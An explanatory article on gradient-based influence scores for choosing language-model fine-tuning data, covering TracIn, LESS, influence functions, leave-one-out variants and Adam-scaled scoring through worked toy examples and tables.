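# Gradient-based influence scores for training examples in language model fine-tuning

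## What an influence score is meant to predict

An influence score estimates how much training a language model on one example would reduce the model's error on a chosen task. Engineers use these scores to select which examples to include in a training set. They compute the scores from gradients, which any training program already produces, so scoring an example takes far less computation than training the model once with it and once without it.

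A team might have about 270,000 instructions with good answers, gathered from public datasets, and want a model that can answer a question from a passage of text in any of nine languages. It might have only one sample question per language and be able to train on only 5% of the collection, or about 13,500 examples. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) set up almost exactly this problem in *LESS*, and much of the evidence on influence scores comes from their setting or a variation on it. Training on the whole collection would take twenty times as much computation, and the researchers point out in *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a Princeton University blog post about the method, that using all the available data can hurt a specific skill.

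The collection is the candidate pool, the sample questions form the validation set (some papers call it the query set), and the number of examples the team keeps is the selection budget. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal solution as the subset, among all those that fit the budget, whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the validation set. Nobody can compute this, because the number of ways to pick 13,500 examples out of 270,000 has more than 23,000 digits, and each subset would need its own training run. Practitioners therefore score examples one at a time and keep the best. Some of the problems with influence scores come from judging examples individually instead of as a set.

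### Training vocabulary

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on pairs of instructions and answers. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. Xia and colleagues define the loss of an example as the average over the answer's tokens only. If the model assigns every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69, and a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The validation loss is the average example loss over the validation set.

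A model's behavior depends on its parameters, written θ, and even a small language model has billions of them. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, multiplies the average by the learning rate (a small number that sets the step size), and subtracts the result from the parameters. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through a run.

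LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computation and storage this requires by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. *LESS* trained 135 million parameters this way on Llama-2-7B, or 1.95% of the model's roughly seven billion, which shrank the gradients proportionally.

The last term, rank correlation, is used to test scores. It compares two orderings of the same items, and is 1 when the orders agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version is the usual choice. It suits data selection because someone who keeps the top 5% of examples needs the scores to be in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong.

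### Three quantities that share a name

"Influence" has several definitions in this literature, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call some of them orthogonal in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Three of these definitions are relevant here. Sign conventions vary between papers, but below, a positive number always means that the example helped.

The narrowest is the effect of one update. Take the model as it stands at step *t*, make one training step on example *z*, and compare the validation loss before and after:

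$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) bases its method, TracIn, on the sum of this quantity over every step that used the example. If each step uses a single example, the sums for all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in loss over the run. When a step uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide its effect on the loss among the examples, so the division has to be approximated. The definition also applies to an example the model has never trained on, since one can consider how a step on it would have changed the loss at each saved checkpoint. Data selection needs this because most of the pool is still unused when it is scored.

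A wider definition looks at the end of the run. Go back to the step where the model trained on *z*, drop *z* from that batch, and repeat all the later steps with the same batches in the same order. If θ′ denotes the parameters of the altered run and *T* its last step, the effect of the example is

$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta'_T) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$$

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures how the final model would change if an example were removed from one training step and the rest of training continued as before. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced the underlying idea, but it removes the example from every step that used it, which is equivalent only when training lasts one epoch. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave the one-step version its current name. Unlike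 the one-update effect, this measure includes the effects of later training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a document about quantum computing that appears early in training. If many similar documents follow, the early one ends up mattering little because the model learns much the same thing from them, but it keeps its influence if there are few others on the subject.

Ordinary leave-one-out, the oldest of the three, compares the final validation loss of a model trained on the full dataset with that of a new model trained from scratch without *z*. The traditional theory assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is true for models that have strongly convex loss functions (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and are trained to convergence. Language models meet neither condition. They often see their data only once or a few times, and the order affects the result.

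The definitions can give different values even for a model with one parameter. Suppose θ starts at 0, the validation loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the training set contains two identical copies of an example with that same loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the first copy moves θ to 0.5 and a step on the second moves it to 0.75. The validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031, so the one-update effect of the first copy is 0.375. If the first copy is dropped from its step and the rest of training is rerun, θ ends at 0.5 and the loss at 0.125. The copy's trajectory-specific leave-one-out is then 0.094, a quarter of its one-update effect. If training instead continues until the loss stops falling, θ reaches 1 whether the dataset has one copy or two, so ordinary leave-one-out is zero.

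Pruthi and colleagues use duplicates as an argument against leave-one-out, since deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. That objection is fair if the aim is to explain a model, but if the aim is to choose data, duplicates are at least as much of a problem for the one-update effect. In the toy model, both copies get 0.375 when scored from the same starting point, and the two scores add up to more than the total loss that could be removed. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, which would rate two duplicates equally highly, as if the second helped as much as the first.

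The gradient-based scores in *LESS* and TracIn approximate the effect of single updates. Xia and colleagues state that this kind of influence permits counterfactual reasoning about one optimization step at a time, not about the whole of training. Researchers often test the scores against effects that extend beyond a single step. For example, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, take trajectory-specific leave-one-out as the ground truth and report the rank correlation with it. Fidelity is the agreement between scores and the measured effect of examples on the loss.

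The team with nine sample questions has a different goal, downstream performance. It wants a model that answers more test questions correctly after training on all 13,500 chosen examples together. A faithful score does not guarantee this, since selecting by it can fill the budget with near-copies. Lowering the validation loss may not be enough either, because Xia and colleagues warn that in instruction tuning a lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy.

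### The cost of measuring influence directly

Leave-one-out for a whole pool takes one training run per example, plus one with nothing removed. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reproduces a table of compute requirements for LESS that allows a rough estimate for the pool of 270,000 examples. Four epochs of LoRA training on 5% of the pool took 6 hours on a single A100, a data-center GPU. A run on the full pool should then take about 120 hours, so 270,000 runs would take about 32 million GPU-hours, or about 3,700 years on one GPU. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out skips the steps before the deletion, which halves the compute on average but still leaves it infeasible. Hara and colleagues already considered the exact computation demanding at around 100 examples.

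Even with enough compute for retraining, the effect of removing one example is hard to measure. Removing one example among hundreds of thousands barely changes the final model, while a different random seed, which changes things like the starting values and the order of the data, can change it more. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that noise from retraining often hides the effect of a single removal. Averaging over many seeds reduces this noise but multiplies the number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to measure the removal of just 50 examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), which used a small network on a small tabular dataset, the averages took hundreds of seeds to become reliable. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out avoids most of this noise because the altered run shares its seed and batches with the original,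 but its result holds only for that run.

Researchers can also remove large random groups of examples and check whether the scores predict which removals harm the model's performance most. This gives a stronger signal, but they must still retrain the model for each group, usually several times. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write that the computation required limits such evaluation to small scales. Their statistical corrections cut the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five, on models no larger than GPT-2. This helps people who validate scoring methods, but not a team that wants a score for each of 270,000 examples.

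### From robust statistics to LESS

Statisticians were the first to face this problem, with outliers that could pull a regression line far from the rest of the data. In 1974 Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which gives the change in an estimate when one observation gains a tiny amount of weight. Later work in the 1970s showed how to calculate the effect of deleting a point from a linear regression without refitting the model.

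Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to deep learning. Their formula multiplies the gradient of the test loss, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient of the training example's loss, in that order. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves, and its inverse accounts for how the rest of the data limits a change in the model's parameters. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the derivation assumes a convex loss and a model that has reached the minimum, and the inverse Hessian of a large network takes a great deal of computation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it for models of up to 52 billion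 parameters, but acknowledged that influence functions in neural networks match the results of retraining poorly.

TracIn (2020) avoids the Hessian by using only gradients from checkpoints saved during training. Pruthi and colleagues used it mainly to find mislabeled images. LESS adapted the idea to choose fine-tuning data for language models, with changes to handle Adam, answers of different lengths and very large gradients. *LESSER* (October 2026) still measures its savings against LESS.

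### The LESS test setting

Xia and colleagues assembled their pool from four public datasets, which people had written or annotated.

| Dataset | Examples | Content | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Flan V2 | 100,000 | Existing language-processing datasets recast as instructions | 31.2 |
| CoT | 100,000 | Existing datasets with written-out reasoning | 53.2 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | Instructions and answers written from scratch | 91.3 |
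| Open Assistant 1 | 55,668 | Conversations written from scratch | 212.5 |

The pool contains 270,679 examples, so a 5% budget allows 13,534. The researchers say the pool has no obvious in-domain data for the three target benchmarks.

| Target | What it tests | Validation examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 285 (5 per subject) | 18,721 |
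| TyDiQA | Finding an answer in a passage, in 9 languages | 9 (1 per language) | 1,713 |
| BBH | 23 hard reasoning tasks | 69 (3 per task) | 920 |

The researchers mainly used Llama-2-7B, but also Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They trained with LoRA for four epochs with a batch size of 128, which is a little over 420 steps for a 5% subset. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

Xia and colleagues used the validation examples to guide the selection, to serve as worked examples in the prompt at test time, and to choose which epoch's checkpoint to evaluate on the final test. They concede that choosing a checkpoint on so few examples could introduce some bias, though they did not find that it changed the comparison between methods.

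All three models date from 2023 and the study from 2024, so its results describe systems well behind those of late 2026. Later sections present newer tests alongside these results, including Deng and colleagues' fidelity measurements on Llama 3.2-1B and Nayak and colleagues' comparisons, which cover other candidate pools and more recent models.

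## The first-order estimate

Directly measuring the one-update effect of 270,000 candidates would require taking a training step on each one, rerunning the model on the validation set, and undoing the step. The first-order estimate predicts each effect from two gradients at the current parameters, without taking the step. TracIn and LESS both build on this estimate.

### The derivation

Write $\theta_t$ for the current parameters and $g' = \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)$ for the validation gradient. If the parameters move a short distance, the validation loss changes by roughly the slope times the distance. Taylor's theorem gives the precise version:

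$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) = \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) + g' \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) + O(\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert^2)$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The last term covers the effects of curvature. It shrinks with the square of the step's length, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. The first-order approximation leaves this term out.

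The step itself comes from the optimizer. Plain SGD, training on a single example $z$ with gradient $g = \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t)$, subtracts $\eta g$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Substituting $-\eta g$ for the change in parameters gives

$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta \, g' \cdot g$$

The left side is the one-update effect, so the influence score for one step is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The score is positive if a step that lowers the example's own loss also lowers the validation loss, and negative if the step raises the validation loss. Pruthi and colleagues note that other optimizers need a different substitution, which the next section gives for Adam.

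The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a program computes $g'$ once for the whole validation set. Each candidate then needs one gradient and one dot product. The derivation doesn't require a candidate to resemble the validation questions in topic or language. Xia and colleagues consider this especially useful when the pool and the target task differ, as in their setting.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and a validation gradient of $g' = (1, 1)$. Candidate A has gradient $(4, 0)$ and candidate B has gradient $(0, 1)$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted drop in validation loss is 0.01 × (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) = 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B. A team with room for one example would take A. Both gradients are at 45 degrees to the validation gradient, so A scores higher only because its gradient is longer.

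### Summing over a run

Most runs train on an example more than once, and TracIn adds up the estimate over every step that used it. Doing this exactly requires the parameters at each of those steps, which amounts to replaying the run. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a handful of saved checkpoints, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta_i)$$

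This estimate assumes that each example is used once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate $\eta_i$. It approximates the parameters at the step where the example is used by those at the next checkpoint.

Unlike the exact one-update effects, the first-order estimates need not add up to the total fall in loss. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, two training steps lowered the validation loss by 0.469, but the estimates for those steps, 0.5 and 0.125, add up to 0.625.

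The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabeled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Checkpoints from the end of training added little because the gradients were tiny by then. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of the run came closer to the full sum than the last checkpoint. Weighting all checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate gave similar results on the photographs.

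Xia and colleagues take one checkpoint per epoch and weight it by that epoch's average learning rate. The learning rate usually falls steadily during instruction tuning, so if they used the rate at the exact step, an example could score higher just because it came up earlier.

So far each step has used one example. With a batch of $b$ examples, SGD follows their average gradient, so the predicted drop for the whole step is

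$$\frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{j=1}^{b} g' \cdot g_j$$

This is a sum, and each example's share is its single-example score divided by $b$. If A and B formed a batch of two, their shares would be 0.02 and 0.005. Dividing by $b$ doesn't change the ranking, because $b$ is the same for every candidate, so Xia and colleagues score examples as if the batch size were one. The sum separates by example only because the approximation leaves out curvature. The curvature term contains a product for every pair of examples in the batch, which can't be attributed to either example alone.

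### When the estimate fails

To see how large the omitted term can be, suppose the validation loss has constant curvature, described by its Hessian $H$. The formula then needs only one more term to become exact:

$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) = \eta \, g' \cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2} \eta^2 \, g^{\top} H g$$

Let $H = \text{diag}(10, 1)$, so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. At a learning rate of 0.01, the correction for A is ½ × 0.0001 × 10 × 16 = 0.008, so the true drop is 0.032 instead of 0.04. The correction for B is only 0.00005.

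| Learning rate | A, estimated drop | A, true drop | B, estimated drop | B, true drop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies the estimate by ten but the correction by a hundred. At 0.1, the estimate for A is a drop of 0.4, but the loss actually rises by 0.4 because the step goes far past the minimum along the steep direction.

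The ranking becomes wrong before that. B becomes the better choice once the learning rate passes about 0.038, but A's first-order score stays four times B's because the learning rate multiplies both scores equally. A first-order ranking from a single checkpoint cannot change with the learning rate, although the true ranking does.

The highest-scoring examples are the most prone to this error. A score grows in proportion to the length of an example's gradient, while the correction grows with the square of that length. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring examples will therefore tend to pick ones whose benefit the estimate exaggerates.

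Whether the estimate's error matters in practice depends on the learning rate and the curvature together. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each training step. This supports using the estimate for single steps in a small network. The error accumulates over longer stretches of training, and Deng and colleagues find that it grows with both the learning rate and the number of steps that follow.

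### The circularity problem

The derivation assumes small steps and little interaction between examples. It also assumes that the gradients are computed at parameters the real run will pass through. This is harder to arrange because those parameters depend on the training data, which have not been chosen yet. Xia and colleagues call the selection problem circular because the scores determine the data, the data determine the checkpoints, and the checkpoints determine the scores.

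The two-parameter model illustrates how quickly this can matter. Suppose the pool holds many examples like A, all with gradient $(4, 0)$, and the team trains on them at a learning rate of 0.01. For simplicity, assume that gradient stays fixed as the model changes. Each step moves the first parameter by 0.04, which, with a curvature of 10, lowers the first entry of the validation gradient by 0.4.

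| Steps already taken on examples like A | Validation gradient | Score of A | Score of B |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.6, 1) | 0.024 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1) | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.008 | 0.01 |

After two steps on examples like A, B scores higher than A, and after three, training on another example like A would do harm. If the team had trained on examples like B instead, A's score would have stayed at 0.04. The initial ranking was correct at first, but training on examples like A made it wrong. A real model can move in far more directions and takes much smaller steps, so the reversal may take longer. But a run on 5% of the pool in *LESS* lasts more than 400 steps, so the ranking could still reverse during training.

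Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with warmup training, a short run on a random part of the pool, and take the checkpoints from that run. The scores therefore estimate what an extra step on an example would have done during the warmup run. They apply to the final run only to the extent that gradients in the two runs are similar. An alternative is to rescore the candidates as training proceeds, but this gives up the convenience of a fixed list.

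Scoring an example does not require training on it, so Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shall Your Data Strategy Work?*, could judge types of training data before collecting large amounts of them. They fine-tuned a Chinese version of Llama-2-7B on 6,400 examples, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and scored a few probe examples held out of training. They divided each dot product by $g' \cdot g'$, so a score of 1 means that training on the probe helps as much as training on the evaluation example itself.

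Some of the probes showed the model how to rewrite a vague request as a clear one. On clearly worded questions from other tasks, their average score began below zero and rose during training to become positive, but never exceeded about 0.015. Whether this data looked harmful or helpful would therefore have depended on whether a team checked only the early checkpoints or only the later ones. The scores are small and come from about ten examples, so they are weak evidence of how useful such data is, but they illustrate that an example's score, and even its sign, can depend on where in training the checkpoint comes from.

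### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang's formula contains the same two gradients but describes a different experiment. Suppose training has reached parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let the model settle at the new minimum. The gradient of the weighted loss must be zero there:

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta) = 0$$

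where $J$ is the average training loss. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, shows how the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, whereas the correction in the previous example used the Hessian of the validation loss. Adding one copy of $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$, as Grosse and colleagues explain, and removing one corresponds to $-1/n$. The predicted fall in validation loss from adding the example is then

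$$\frac{1}{n} \, g'^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

with both gradients taken at $\theta^*$. Without the inverse Hessian, only the dot product remains, apart from a constant.

The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose that $g'$, A and B have the same gradients as before, now at a converged model, and that the training loss has curvature 10 along A's gradient and 1 along B's. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, A scores 4/10 = 0.4 and B scores 1, so B ranks first. Moving the parameters in A's direction would raise the loss on many of the other training examples, so A has less effect on them.

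Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian in a simple classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. The influence-function formula, which includes the inverse Hessian, correctly identified many images with the same label as the test image as harmful.

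That classifier met the formula's assumptions, which language models generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke down the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks into five parts. Most of it came from three of them:

- Influence functions describe a model that continues from its trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may settle in a different minimum.
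- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its curvatures, called damping, which has the effect of holding the model near its current parameters.
- Networks usually stop training before they converge, so part of what retraining measures is simply the effect of training for longer.

The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations numerically were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the model would change if it adjusted to one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. This is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a new fine-tuning run would produce.

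*Distributional Training Data Attribution* later proved that convexity, one of the traditional assumptions, is unnecessary. Under certain conditions, if SGD settles into a local minimum, the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight approaches the influence-function formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on a small regression task, the correlation between predictions from the derivative and from the formula rose to about 90% late in training. Convergence is still necessary, and a fine-tuning run of a few epochs may stop well short of it.

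The benefit of the Hessian is also hard to obtain in practice for fine-tuned language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and checked whether the top-scoring training example was of the same kind as the test example, such as one expressing the same emotion. They compared the plain dot product with LiSSA, a standard way to approximate the inverse Hessian. The two methods' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other in 16 of 18 comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and uncertain convergence, among other causes. The test is indirect, because an example of a different kind might still lower the loss, but it gives little reason to compute an approximate Hessian.

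### Between one step and convergence

A fine-tuning run lies somewhere between the single step of the dot product and the complete convergence of the influence function. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* contains a formula that connects them. Suppose an example keeps contributing the same average gradient for $K$ steps, and the curvature stays constant. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the example's total effect on the parameters is proportional to its gradient times

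$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

When the curvature is low, this factor is close to $\eta K$, the learning rate times the number of steps, as it would be if every step simply added to the last. When the curvature is high, it is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the influence-function formula. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are as follows.

| Curvature | Dot product | Influence function | 100 steps of training |
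|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.995 |

The dot product gives too much weight to steep directions, where later steps undo most of the change. The influence function gives far too much weight to flat directions, where the model would need a very long run to move as far as the formula predicts. Damping limits this error. The same paper points out that adding $1/(\eta K)$ to each curvature before inverting it gives a pattern similar to the last column, so a damped influence function behaves somewhat like a run that stopped early.

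After 100 steps, the values for A and B are 0.4 and 0.63. Their ranking reverses after about 50 steps, even though the learning rate is small enough for the first-order estimate to rank them correctly at the first step. A good estimate of the effect of one update can therefore poorly predict the effect at the end of a run.

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out concerns exactly this later effect, and Hara and colleagues derived a first-order formula for it. In the form that Deng and colleagues give, the effect of dropping $z$ from step $s$ is

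$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta'_T) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s \, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla \ell(z; \theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each factor in the product describes what one later step does to the original change. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, each later step keeps 90% of the change, and after 50 steps about 0.5% remains. With a curvature of 1, about 60% remains. The dot-product score leaves out all of these factors and takes the validation gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end.

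In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the three formulas give very different scores for the first of the two identical examples. Each score is a tolerable estimate of the effect its formula targets, but a bad estimate of the other two effects. The dot product gives 0.5, while the true one-update effect is 0.375. Hara and colleagues' formula gives 0.0625, while the true trajectory-specific effect is 0.094. The influence function gives zero because both gradients are zero at convergence, and the true effect of leaving out one copy and retraining to convergence is also zero.

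Each formula leaves out something important for choosing data. The dot product can score examples the model has never seen, at any checkpoint, but it does not account for whether later training will erase or duplicate what the model learned from an example. Hara and colleagues' formula accounts for later steps, but only along the path of a recorded run, with particular batches in a particular order. It describes small changes to that run, not a new run on a different 5% of the pool.

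The influence function is calculated without a record of the training path, so it does not account for the order of the examples. It also does not account for separate stages of training, which is awkward for fine-tuning because the model has already been pretrained on other data. If researchers apply the formula to both datasets together, they treat the final model as optimal for both, even though fine-tuning may have made it forget some of the pretraining data.

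## Using Adam's state in the score

The dot-product score assumes a plain SGD step, which depends only on the example's own gradient. An Adam step also depends on the gradients of earlier batches, so training on the same example can have a different effect on the validation loss.

Switching to SGD would keep the influence scores simple but produce worse models, so Xia and colleagues kept Adam and changed the score. When they fine-tuned on a random 25% of their pool with each optimizer, the average over their three benchmarks was 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with SGD. Most of the gap came from TyDiQA, where the results were 53.1 and 47.3.

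### The Adam direction

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. One averages recent gradients and usually goes by the name of momentum. The other averages their squares. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, a study of data selection during pretraining, give the standard update. For a gradient $g$ at step $t$, it is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

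$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Every operation works entry by entry. With the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a new gradient makes up 10% of the first average and its square makes up 0.1% of the second. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the versions with hats correct this. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

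The square root of $\hat v_t$ is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of a parameter's recent gradients. Because Adam divides by it, a gradient of a given size moves a parameter further if that parameter's gradients are usually small.

The Adam direction of an example $z$, written $\Gamma(z, \theta_t)$, is the fraction $\hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$ that results when Adam takes in the gradient of $z$ alone. Substituting $-\eta\,\Gamma$ for the change in parameters gives the new estimate:

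$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta \, g' \cdot \Gamma(z, \theta_t)$$

The validation gradient $g'$ stays unscaled because it only measures the slope of the loss, and Adam never takes a step on the validation set. The stored averages come from warmup training. Xia and colleagues note that using them makes the selection problem more circular, since the optimizer state now depends on earlier training data as well as the checkpoint. LESS then compresses the directions with a random projection and compares them by cosine similarity instead of dot product.

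The formula that Xia and colleagues print differs from standard Adam:

$$\Gamma = \frac{m^{t+1}}{\sqrt{v^{t+1} + \epsilon}}, \qquad m^{t+1} = \frac{\beta_1 m^t + (1-\beta_1)\, g}{1 - \beta_1^t}, \qquad v^{t+1} = \frac{\beta_2 v^t + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2}{1 - \beta_2^t}$$

The printed recursion includes the correction for the zero start, so each step would correct an average that earlier steps had already corrected. If the gradient were 1 at every step, the standard corrected average would stay at 1, but the printed one would reach about 5.3 at the second step and 18 at the third. The exponent $t$ is also correct only if steps are counted from one, because counting from zero makes the first denominators zero. Both are probably notation errors. In standard Adam, the correction multiplies every parameter's entry by nearly the same factor, so it has almost no effect on a ranking from one checkpoint.

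The position of $\epsilon$ could matter more. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the denominator stays above $10^{-4}$ if $\epsilon$ is inside the square root, but only above $10^{-8}$ if it is outside. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over the 135 million trainable parameters in LESS has entries of about $9 \times 10^{-5}$, already below $10^{-4}$. With $\epsilon$ inside the root, a parameter whose gradients were ten times smaller than that would get less than a tenth of the weight that standard Adam gives it. If the software follows the printed formula, its scores could therefore be closer to plain SGD scores than true Adam scores would be.

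### How the stored averages affect the ranking

In the earlier two-parameter model, the validation gradient is (1, 1), candidate A's gradient is (4, 0) and candidate B's is (0, 1). Their dot products with the validation gradient are 4 and 1, so A ranks first. If the stored RMS gradients are (4, 0.5), dividing by them gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. The dot products become 1 and 2, so B now ranks first. This happens because A's gradient is a typical size for the first parameter, while B's is twice the typical size for the second.

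The scaling can also make a helpful example look harmful. A candidate with gradient (4, −1) has a plain dot product of 3, but after scaling it is 1 − 2 = −1. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* that Adam's scaling factors are all positive, so they never change the sign of a single parameter's contribution. But they do change the size of each contribution, which can change the sign of the total.

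Momentum does not change a ranking by dot product, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Suppose the stored average gradient is (2, 0.2). Adam gives it a weight of 0.9, so it adds 0.9 × (2/4 + 0.2/0.5) = 0.81 to each dot product. A's own gradient adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and B's adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, for totals of 0.91 and 1.01. The 0.81 is still part of the predicted fall in loss. Momentum does affect a cosine score, because it changes the length and angle of each Adam direction.

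This separation is exact only if the scaling is the same for every candidate. In a real Adam update, the scaling isn't quite the same because the candidate's squared gradient enters $v_t$ before the division. The next table adds two candidates with very large gradients and leaves out $\epsilon$ and bias correction.

| Candidate | Gradient | Plain dot product | Scaled dot product | Adam, frozen scaling | Adam, exact |
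|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| C | (0, 50) | 50 | 100 | 10.81 | 3.57 |
| D | (80, 10) | 90 | 40 | 4.81 | 4.07 |

The exact update barely changes the scores of A and B. C's gradient for the second parameter is 100 times its usual size. This enlarges the denominator of C's update and cuts its score by two thirds. D's gradient is 20 times the usual size for both parameters, and its score falls much less, so D ranks above C. With these settings, a candidate's squared gradient adds as much to the denominator as the stored average does once the gradient is about 32 times its usual size.

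The nonlinearity also prevents credit from being divided cleanly among the examples in a batch. The batch formula for SGD carries over to Adam only if the scaling is frozen, though Xia and colleagues describe the extension as straightforward. Under the exact update, the denominator depends on the whole batch's gradient, so the batch's Adam direction is not the average of its examples' directions.

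Large batches make this less of a problem than the table suggests. In a batch of 128, C's gradient of 50 would add only about 0.4 to the batch average, which is too little to change $v_t$ noticeably. Frozen scaling may therefore describe a real run better than an exact Adam step on one example does.

Fan and colleagues derive the simplest version of frozen-state scoring by holding the stored averages fixed, dropping the momentum constant and setting the 0.1 in front of the candidate's gradient to 1:

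$$s(z) = g' \cdot \frac{g}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

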